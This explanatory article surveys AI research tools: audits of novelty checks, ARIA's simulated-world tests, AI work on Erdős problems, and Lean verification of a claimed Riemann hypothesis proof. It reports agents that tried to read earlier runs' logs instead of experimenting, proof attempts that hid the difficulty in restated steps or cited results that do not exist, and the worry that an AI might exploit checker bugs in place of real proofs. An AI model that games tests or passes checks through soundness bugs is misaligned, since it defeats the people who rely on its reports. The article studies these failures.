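This doesn't contradict the blind comparison, whose reviewers may never have seen the sources. The experts' search was a stricter test of novelty, although they had limited time and searched only papers available by April 2024. All 50 documents were AI-written, so we don't know how much borrowing the same experts would find in human proposals if they assumed plagiarism there too. The results also concern models from 2024.

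### The 2026 audit of existing checks

In *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested seven existing novelty checks and their own new check, ClaimNov, on 1,060 proposals. Six of the existing checks use a language model as judge, and the team ran these with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026).

The team created proposals that were certainly not new by having the model disguise each of 95 recent conference papers in four ways, from light rewording to a version that started from a different theory. A check should reject the disguised paper when the original is among the earlier papers it can consult, and accept it when the team removes the original. For new proposals, the team generated 3,000 ideas from papers published in 2025. A second model picked out ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in papers after March 2026 and none that appeared in the closest earlier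 papers. The team used 400 of these as a temporal holdout.

| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected with the original removed (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, version 1 | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| AI Scientist, version 2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| Stanford pipeline | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
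| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

Most of the checks that catch copies also reject many ideas that researchers went on to publish. The team had to choose a pass mark or add a final verdict for ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second version of the AI Scientist, so their results depend partly on the team's choices.

The Stanford filter discarded about 1 per cent of proposals in its original use and 96 per cent of good ideas in the audit. Sakana's first check approved all 12 ideas in 2025 and rejected about half of the good ones in the audit. The newer judge is probably part of the reason. The audit also gave each check a short list of closely related papers, 20 for each disguised paper and up to 400 for each generated idea, while Semantic Scholar covers more than 200 million. A check's rejection rate is therefore hard to interpret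 without knowing the judge and the search. The audit tests how well a model compares an idea with the relevant papers, but hardly tests whether it can find them, which is where the AI Scientist failed on e-fold cross-validation.

### Comparing claims instead of whole proposals

ClaimNov breaks a proposal into one to four claims about its problem, method, resources or results. For each claim it retrieves similar claims from earlier papers, and a language model rates how fully each one covers the new claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (completely). The program converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them, with each match counting half as much as the one above it:

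coverage = (e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

If one earlier paper covers a claim completely and the other nine matches are unrelated, the coverage is 1 divided by about 2, so the claim counts as half new although it isn't new at all. The formula would be a poor check by itself, but a stronger model reads the matched claims and makes the final decision. Without that model, ClaimNov catches 349 of the 380 disguised papers instead of 367. A stricter rule, which rejects a proposal if an earlier paper covers any central claim, catches all 380 but also rejects 56.8 per cent of the later-published ideas, since most good research builds on something known.

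ClaimNov did much worse on disputes from real peer review. Liu and colleagues collected 160 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had said that a particular earlier paper already contained one of a submission's contributions. They mixed that paper with 19 others and used each method to rank all 20. ClaimNov put the reviewer's cited paper at the top in 21 per cent of cases, while ranking papers by how similar their text was to the whole proposal did so in 37 per cent. Reviewers can be wrong about whether earlier work contains a contribution, but even so, neither method could replace a specialist.

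The disguised papers are an easier test, and the same model wrote and judged them. ClaimNov's designers also built the audit. ClaimNov's lead over CoI-Agent on whole proposals is within the margin of error. All the proposals concern AI research.

Liu and Zhai reached a compatible result by testing ten novelty measures without human scores. They changed the set of earlier papers that a paper was compared with and checked whether its novelty score moved in the right direction. When they added an exact copy of the paper, a simple measure of textual similarity lowered the score almost every time. The AI Scientist's check, run on a small older model, did so 70 per cent of the time. They then reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and spread them across several earlier papers. The similarity measure responded correctly in 66 per cent of these cases and the AI Scientist's check in 50 per cent,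 which is no better than chance. The experts who looked for plagiarism gave this kind of borrowing a 4.

### Scientists' ratings and automated judges

Both of these studies cover only AI research. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) covers biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers took 121,640 recent preprints, extracted the question behind each, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses. They then invited the preprints' authors to rate five of the hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

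Three language models rated the hypotheses using the same instructions as the scientists, and their scores did not correlate with the scientists' above 0.35 on any quality. The models tended to give every hypothesis a fairly good score. When Bao and colleagues asked them which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel, the best of the three, which could search the web, was right 43 per cent of the time. The models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

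A small model trained on the scientists' ratings picked the more novel hypothesis in 69 per cent of pairs in biology and 64 per cent in social science. For comparison, conference reviewers agree about which of two papers is better 61 per cent of the time. But the model predicts opinions and does not look anything up. The scientists also rated a hypothesis as less novel the more it resembled their own, so the ratings partly measure how far an idea is from what they had already thought of. Such a model could help decide which ideas to show a scientist first, but it can't establish that an idea hasn't already been published.

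### Worlds with invented laws

ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, avoids the literature. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, built five simulated worlds, one each for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has about five laws that differ from those on Earth. The model cannot have read the answers anywhere, whereas Penadés and Costa could only keep their own result secret. Knowledge of real science may even mislead the model. ARIA keeps the details private so that they stay out of future training data.

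ARIA's system, Albert, has up to 24 hours in each world. One part proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third carries out the experiments with simulated instruments. Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world with GPT-5.5, but only two with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the cause-and-effect world, it found every law with Gemini and all but one with GPT-5.5. In each of the other three worlds, it found at most three of the five laws with either model, and there were some laws that no model found. In early runs, some agents tried to read the logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting, so the team had to isolate the runs from one another.

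These results are good evidence that current models can work out some unfamiliar rules from experiments, which the studies of AI-written papers could not show. But the published score is the best of three runs, which makes an unreliable system look better than it is. A model with a one in three chance of a perfect run would get a perfect published score about 70 per cent of the time.

The test also leaves out much of what makes research hard. The instruments are simulated, and several of the worlds have little or no random noise. Albert doesn't have to work out whether there are laws to find, choose a worthwhile question, or learn what other people have already published. The test also doesn't penalize wrong answers. A model that reports three correct laws and two false ones can score the same as a model that reports only the three correct ones, even though a scientist who received the first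 report would have to work out which two to discard.

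## The Erdős problems: solved, found in the literature, or misread

ARIA had to invent laws of nature to be sure that no model had read the answers. Mathematics seems to offer a simpler test, because mathematicians keep lists of open problems, and a correct answer to one ought to be new. The best-known list is a website that Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester launched in 2023 to collect the questions of Paul Erdős. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of problems. Some have occupied specialists for decades, and others were forgotten until Bloom listed them.

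Bloom marks each problem as open or solved, but "open" means only that he does not know of a solution. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a rule of thumb that "open" means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none. A correct answer to an "open" problem may therefore not be the first.

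### The October 2025 announcement

The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney was using ChatGPT to check the literature when it gave him a reference that solved a problem on Bloom's list. He contacted Mark Sellke, who was on leave from academia to work at OpenAI. Together they used the model to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American.

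Sellke accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found references that he personally had not known about. Weil deleted the post.

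"Found" can mean either locating a paper or working out a proof, but "previously unsolved" ruled out the first meaning. The Decoder notes that the post made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. In November, OpenAI's *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) described the same work as locating published solutions to ten problems "not previously marked as known". Nobody had to withdraw a proof, because the post was wrong only about who had solved the problems and when.

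### Why the search was useful

At the end of October 2025, Bloom's website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Erdős scattered his questions across many disorganised sources, and mathematicians had wasted effort on some that others had already answered, so finding an old solution saves work.

Finding an existing solution in the literature can be hard. Problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős published with Donald Newman in 1977, three years before the question appeared in print. A 1981 paper answers problem 1089 in a passing remark, and its authors seem not to have known that Erdős had asked. Searching for the name of the problem would not turn up papers like these. A language model can do better if it identifies a theorem about something else that implies the answer.

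A reference is also much easier to check than a new proof. A mathematician opens the paper and sees whether the theorem is there and whether it settles the question. This catches the model's mistakes. For example, Feng and colleagues could not find a theorem that Google's agent attributed to a 1992 paper. If the reference holds up, the answer is not new, and it is probably correct because other people have had years to find an error. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the answer is new, as Bekkers's test of search tools on the topic of charitable giving showed. In the months after October, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column, and Scientific American reports that most of this help was literature search.

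### From 700 problems to four new answers

In December 2025 a Google team ran an agent called Aletheia, built on Gemini Deep Think, on all 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. One part of the agent wrote answers in ordinary mathematical language and another part checked them. Mathematicians then graded the answers that passed.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
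| Answers that the agent's own checker passed as potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that the mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

Of the 200 graded answers, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though the agent's checker had passed them. Of the 63 that were technically correct, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one. The most frequent cause of these misreadings was an ambiguous term or piece of notation. Feng and colleagues had not given the agent the definitions on Bloom's website, so a better prompt might have prevented some of them. In other cases, the error was in the website's wording or in Erdős's own papers.

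Of the 13 meaningful answers, the agent took five from the literature and seems to have worked out four on its own that people had already found. The other four appear to be new. That count was once nine, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives five, the figure from an earlier version of the study. The fifth was removed in February 2026, after Wouter van Doorn noticed that the agent's answer to problem 935 used the same construction as a comment he had posted under problem 367 on Bloom's website the previous November. The comment was too recent to be in the model's training data, and according to the logs the agent had not opened that page, so it seems to have rediscovered the construction independently. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

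The experts judged that none of the four remaining answers would make a research paper alone. Grading the most interesting one, the answer to problem 1051, also showed that expert grading is partly a matter of taste. Four of five mathematicians accepted the agent's first answer, while the fifth rejected it because it justified an important step by citing "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it, so the team published an answer from another run. One of the mathematicians, Kevin Barreto, has since formalized the solution in Lean.

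The study is unusually informative because it counts the failures. Announcing only the four new solutions, without the other 696 problems, would have given a very different impression of the agent and hidden most of the human work. Feng and colleagues found that the longest and hardest part of that work was establishing whether the answers were already known and addressed the right question, rather than checking the proofs.

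### An easy answer to a loosely worded problem

Problem 654 concerns n points in the plane, no four of which lie on a circle. It asks whether at least one point must have nearly n different distances to the others. The agent answered no, using points on two perpendicular lines.

Suppose 40 points lie on a horizontal and a vertical line, 20 on each, in mirror-image pairs around the crossing. Any point on the vertical line is equally far from both points in a horizontal pair, so the 20 horizontal points give only ten distances. The other 19 vertical points give at most 19 more. The total is at most 29, while the question requires close to 40. In larger arrangements of this kind, the total stays below three quarters of the number of points.

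To ensure that no four points lay on the same circle, the agent placed the horizontal points at distances from the crossing that were powers of 2, and the vertical points at distances that were powers of 3. A circle meets each line at most twice, so a circle through four of the points would have to pass through two on each line. By a standard geometry theorem, the product of the two horizontal distances would then equal the product of the two vertical ones, which is impossible because no power of 2 above 1 is also a power of 3.

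The argument is correct, but Erdős's earlier papers posed a version of the question that also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out the whole construction. The agent noticed this condition and tried that version too, but its answer was wrong. Erdős described the looser version as "perhaps too optimistic", so he may have left the condition out on purpose. Feng and colleagues count the agent's answer to the looser version as a partial solution and one of their four new answers.

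The mistake is clearer in problem 75, which is about infinite graphs. Erdős stated it correctly in two papers, but in a third he left out a limit on the size of the graph. Bloom's website copied the faulty version. The agent solved that version, and the team learned of the omission only when it consulted outside experts.

### An answer from a 2012 olympiad test

Problem 397 is about the numbers C(n), where C(n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For example, C(2) is 6 and C(3) is 20. The question is whether there are only finitely many ways for two products of these numbers to be equal, with no n used twice.

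The answer is no, because for every whole number k from 3 upwards, the sets {k, 2k − 2, 8k² − 8k + 2} and {k − 1, 2k, 8k² − 8k + 1} give equal products. With k = 3, the sets are {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}. The two smaller numbers in each set give C(3) × C(4) = 20 × 70 = 1,400 and C(2) × C(6) = 6 × 924 = 5,544. C(50) and C(49) make up the difference. Since C(n) is 2(2n − 1)/n times C(n − 1), C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), and 1,400 × 3.96 = 5,544.

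Google's agent found this family in December, but the team held it back while investigating. In January 2026 other people obtained the same counterexample with GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a Lean proof-writing system from the company Harmonic, and announced it as new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that people noticed only afterwards that the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team. Someone discussing the test on a web forum had called the question "too easy".

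Neither model necessarily copied the solution from the forum. Google's team searched its agent's logs and found no sign that it had consulted the solution during the run, but the agent could have learned it in training, which the logs don't cover. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". The automated novelty checks built for AI-written papers would probably have missed the forum too, since they search research papers.

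A perfect check of correctness would have rightly accepted the answers to both 654 and 397. A proof checker determines whether a proof establishes a given statement. Neither the proof nor the statement contains the condition that Erdős left out, or the fact that an examiner in China set the same question in 2012. Someone has to compare the statement with Erdős's papers to find the misreading, and search the existing literature to find the earlier solution.

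An easy answer is the most useful warning sign. When a page of algebra settles a problem that has supposedly been open for decades, a misprint or a forgotten solution is a likely explanation. Feng and colleagues think that even the answers that still look new may be ones that people found years ago and didn't bother to publish. But an easy answer can be both right and new, so its ease is a reason to check the claim more closely, not to reject it.

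### Formal proofs and the meaning of "density"

A second Google team avoided the problem of flawed proofs by having its system write its proofs in Lean. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran their agent on the 353 statements from Erdős problems that volunteers and Google staff had by then written in Lean. The agent drafted a proof, read Lean's error messages, and revised the draft until Lean accepted it or it ran out of attempts. It solved nine of the statements for a few hundred dollars each, not counting what the team spent on the failures.

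Lean marks every unproved step, so it rejected the same kinds of error that Feng's team had to find by reading. In its failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step that restated the goal in slightly different words. In others, it relied on results that it described as established but that did not exist.

People still had to check what the nine statements meant, and the meaning of two of them depended on the word "density". The density of a set is roughly the fraction of whole numbers that belong to it, but this fraction may not approach a single value as more numbers are counted. For example, about 11 per cent of the numbers up to 999 begin with the digit 1, compared with about 56 per cent of the numbers up to 1,999. The fraction keeps moving between these levels, so the set of numbers beginning with 1 has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper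 density of 5/9, but no exact density.

The first part of problem 741 asks whether a set of numbers whose pairwise sums have positive density can always be split into two parts that both have the same property. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, report that the agent disproved this for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density remains open. The answer therefore depends on what "density" means. Formalization helped here because it forced someone to choose a meaning, and the unexpected proofs exposed the ambiguity.

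Tsoukalas and colleagues say their agent resolved nine of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, counting more strictly, say the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, one depended on the meaning of density, one still had an unsolved part, and the agent had proved only a variant of the third. Tsoukalas and colleagues mark the variants in their table, so the disagreement is mainly about what to call a problem.

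The agent also worked on a separate set of 492 conjectures about number sequences, which a language model had translated into Lean. Before attempting each one, it had to prove that the formal definition produced the first few terms of the sequence. This check catches many bad translations without an expert, but misses those that go wrong only later in the sequence. The agent proved 44 conjectures that people then judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved.

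### The record through 2026

In January 2026, number 728 became the first Erdős problem that mathematicians generally credited to an AI system working more or less on its own. GPT-5.2 Pro produced an argument and Aristotle turned it into a Lean proof. KoishiChan, a website user who had found earlier solutions to several problems that AI had supposedly solved first, looked for an earlier solution to 728 and found none, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Tao, who keeps a public record of AI work on the problems, called it a milestone. He added that people had proved similar results by similar methods, and that the website's users first had to reconstruct what Erdős meant to ask.

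In May an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Erdős had made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model, partly because it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Bloom, who had corrected OpenAI the previous October, described the solutions to this and two other famous problems as a watershed. A forgotten solution is much less likely for problems like these, because many specialists had published papers on them.

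*Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems) shows that by 17 October 2026 the database that Bloom and Tao maintain listed 1,221 problems, of which 576 were resolved and 645 were open. The number resolved had risen by 156 in a year, but the number open had fallen by only 40 because the list had grown. Just over half of the resolved problems (313) had solutions in Lean. The resolved total includes solutions by people and solutions found in old papers, so it does not measure what AI has discovered. It also depends on how problems are labelled. *Open Erdös Problems Milestone* (Huschenbeth, 2026) points out that the website counts as open some problems that the database labels "verifiable" or "falsifiable".

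Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark gives a cleaner measure. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially hard and interesting. He approved the Lean version of each in advance. Where Erdős had been vague, he picked the question that best captured the spirit of the problem, usually the hardest one. Each model had one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four models solved none. Astra solved five when given more attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000. Epoch AI (2026), which runs the benchmark, has since recorded solutions to 17 of the 68, including those found by people.

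One of Astra's five is problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The powers of 2 are an example, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give 16 different sums, counting zero for the empty set. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 also works, and its largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that for a set of n numbers, the largest could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that it can fall below any fraction of 2ⁿ, however small, if n is large enough.

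Bloom approved the statement, Lean accepted the proof, and mathematicians had worked on the question for decades, so there is little doubt that the result is faithfully stated, correct and new. The proof is taking longer to understand, but Bloom found the argument more natural after rewriting it in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), and he has published a detailed sketch. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such sketches as placeholders until experts write a full paper.

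## The Riemann hypothesis: certifying a proof that nobody had read

Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, a number theorist, spent months working with Claude, the company's AI model, on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he released it on 20 November 2026. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. Bloom could rewrite Astra's proof of Erdős problem 1 in terms he found more natural, but nobody could immediately do the same for this one. Yet about a day after its release, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof.

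### What the hypothesis says

The zeta function takes a number s and gives the infinite sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …. When s is 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler found that a product with one factor for each prime number gives the same total. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains why. The factor for 2 is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, and the factor for 3 is 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …. Multiplying all the factors produces 1/12ˢ, for example, exactly once, as 1/4ˢ × 1/3ˢ, because 12 breaks down into primes in only one way. The function's behaviour therefore depends on how the primes are distributed.

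Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on), and these are called the trivial zeros. It has infinitely many other zeros, including one at about 1/2 + 14.13i. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all these other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which would put them on a single vertical line.

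The positions of the zeros limit how irregular the primes can be. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual smooth estimate, the logarithmic integral, gives about 130 too many. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimate for primes below a million cannot exceed about 550. A zero to the right of the line would cause much larger errors among sufficiently large numbers.

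### The release and the four questions

People announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, writes that this one stands apart because Alpöge is a serious number theorist and because there was no paper, only a four-page note and the code. The code also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes with a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those ending in 7.

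Alpöge said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, far too long to be worth posting. He later admitted on X that this figure was a joke. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was about 60,000 pages. The joke doesn't affect the proof, but outlets had repeated the number, and no program could have caught it. The record of how the proof came about is also thin, since the note gives only a rough timeline that Claude compiled afterwards.

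Earlier expert opinion gave good reason to doubt the claim. Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, recalls that Terence Tao said on a podcast in October that AI still could not tackle the hypothesis, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. There was also no paper to read, so the case for believing the proof rested entirely on checks of the code.

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had written on his blog Xena that anyone who hears that Lean has verified a theorem should ask whether the Lean statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it really proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean itself.

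### Reading the statement

The Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis is one line long. It means that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. This line was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so Alpöge did not have to write it. Hales says Mathlib contains nearly 300,000 theorems from more than 700 contributors. Experts in Lean and in number theory had examined the statement long before anyone had a proof of it.

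Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests the statement by removing its conditions one at a time. Without the condition on even numbers, the statement is false, because the function is zero at −2. The condition that s is not 1 comes from the way Lean handles functions. The zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction gives about −0.977 there. When David Loeffler first announced a formal version of the hypothesis, it lacked this condition, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the arbitrary value had been 0, that version would have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers. Mathlib includes a proof that the value is not 0, so the condition makes no difference.

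Buzzard's misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem is false because it lets a, b and c in aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ be zero, so no proof of it will ever compile. Trying to prove a statement can therefore expose this kind of mistake. Requiring only a to be positive does not fix the statement, since 1³ + 0³ = 1³. Both a and b must be positive, which makes c positive too.

A mistake that makes a theorem trivially true is more dangerous than one that makes it false, because a valid proof rules out only the latter. Suppose someone means to require a natural number a to be positive, but types a < 0 instead of 0 < a. No natural number is below zero, so the theorem covers no cases, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it.

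This matters for the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that Axiom proved in Lean in October. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. A Lean version has to define everything on that list, and Mathlib lacks most of the sporadic groups. Axiom's roughly 5,600 lines of definitions come from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems, and the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines of that library.

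Buzzard says that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is good evidence against one kind of error. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were too loose and included groups that don't belong, the theorem would be weaker than the classification and possibly much easier to prove. Only a reader can find that error. For the Riemann hypothesis, the reader has one line to check, and it uses definitions that many other people also use.

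The release contains four other theorems, whose statements Alpöge supplied himself. One restates the hypothesis and three concern L-functions. Including Mathlib's line, a reader has about twenty lines to check. According to the page, two of the three statements about L-functions depend on a strict inequality, because some L-functions have a column of zeros with real part 0. In their announcement, the communities certify only the Riemann hypothesis.

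### Compiling the code and comparing the theorems

To compile a Lean library, a computer runs its code, which constructs each proof in full and has Lean check it. Large libraries can be hard to compile. In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI agents had written in 11 days. It had 13 million lines, whereas the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture had 500,000 and took people about 20 working years. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the Fermat proof, he tried to compile it, but his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

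Alpöge published his code for anyone to download. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A file can compile in Lean without proving its theorem, because Lean lets an author leave gaps. The word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Overreacted's tutorial *The Math Is Haunted* uses it to state that 2 = 2 before proving it. Lean issues a warning but carries on, so the author can finish another part first. An author can also add an axiom, which is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Someone who added the axiom that 2 = 3 could then prove anything.

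Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list also shows any leftover "sorry". Alpöge's five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal.

Even this list can mislead. *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, includes a 2023 case in which Jannis Limperg proved a contradiction and the axiom list did not reveal it. Jason Rute complained that the community had no clear standard for confirming a Lean proof of a famous problem. He asked for trusted "challenge files", each stating a theorem with "sorry" in place of its proof, and for thorough testing of Comparator, which compares such a file with a submitted proof.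 Elliot Glazer imagined a website where anybody could paste in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and get a verdict.

Eleven months later, the community used much the same procedure. Volunteers wrote a challenge file that imported only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could affect its definitions. Without this safeguard, a library could in principle define its own "zeta function" with no zeros that violate the hypothesis, then prove a theorem about that function instead. Comparator and a second tool both confirmed that the statement of Alpöge's theorem exactly matched Mathlib's.

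The most detailed public log from the first day is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT had these results by 22:05 UTC on 20 November:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Axioms behind the five theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Lean's own kernel, file by file | Accepted every file |
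| nanoda, on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| con-leche, on the exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| lean4lean, file by file | Accepted every file, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |
| Comparing the five theorems with the challenge file | All match, according to con-leche |
| Lean's own kernel, on the exported proof | Still running |

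The export is an inert file of about 62 gigabytes that contains the finished proof but none of the code that built it. Checking it separately prevents hidden instructions in the code from interfering with the checkers. The 21 November announcement reports that Lean's kernel accepted the export as well.

### What a kernel does and how one failed

A kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof. The rest of Lean helps people and AI systems write proofs, and bugs there do little harm because the kernel checks every resulting proof. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that people can export the finished proof and check it with a separate program, even on another machine.

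The kernel checks a proof by making a great many small comparisons. Suppose a library theorem says that every number divisible by 4 is even. A proof that 12 is even can apply this theorem if it includes a proof that 12 is divisible by 4. If it instead includes a proof that 16 is divisible by 4, the kernel rejects it, because that is not the statement the theorem requires.

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating sequences of numbers. It contained no "sorry", and Lean accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement, true or false, follows. Accepting a proof of a contradiction is a soundness bug, the most serious kind of bug a proof assistant can have. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report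 (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

The bug arose with certain data types that contain other data types. To handle these, the kernel builds an auxiliary type, but it lost any parameter that the type's fields did not use, so it never inspected what the author had put there. Lean's ordinary input would have caught the error, so the proof had to send its definition straight to the kernel.

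nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language, also accepted the false proof. It did inspect the parameter, but it had an unrelated bug, and Kumar's proof happened to fit both. Its developers had already fixed that bug, but the check used a version about a week old. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

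In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the logician Lawrence Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compares such a checker to a spare car that breaks down along with the first. De Moura, who created Lean, replies that the false proof needed two separate bugs to pass and that users should keep both programs up to date. His point is fair, since the current nanoda should have rejected the proof. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. The number of checkers therefore overstates the protection if some of them share a design.

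### Checkers that come with a proof

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes two worries that followed. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and an AI system might exploit one instead of finding the proof people had asked for. Joachim Breitner has not seen an AI agent try this without being told to, but he still wanted a checker that was mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem. He began in July by explaining an idea to Claude. The resulting version was too slow, and he abandoned it.

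Its successor, con-leche, is written in Lean. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out both programming mistakes like the one in July and flaws in Lean's underlying logic.

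Two gaps remain. The official Lean kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a faulty proof through, if this particular proof happened to trigger it. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain errors. To guard against these, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and used a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. An error would now have to affect both languages in the same way. De Moura says that con-leche is not bulletproof. The announcement's statement that the two checkers "cannot accept a false proof" is a little too strong, because it holds for their algorithms but not for every machine that runs them.

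The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean did not support one of the definitions in Alpöge's proof, so they stopped without accepting or rejecting it. Sutherland had to build a newer version of con-leche to get the result in the table.

Claude, one company's AI model, was involved in almost every stage. It helped to find the Riemann proof and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland ran his checks with the help of Claude Code. Sceptics would have good reason to object if everything depended on those parts, but Lean's official kernel and nanoda do not come from Claude, and other people repeated the checks on other machines. Sutherland also published digital fingerprints of his files so that others can confirm they are checking the same proof.

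### Two earlier results that experts read

Claude had already produced a result about the zeta function that people could read. In August Anthropic reported that an unreleased version had raised the share of nontrivial zeros known to lie on the critical line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked it to make a serious attempt at the hypothesis itself. Its first 650 ideas all failed. In a second attempt, about 60 copies of the model worked for a day and a half, checking one another's work and searching 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found the result.

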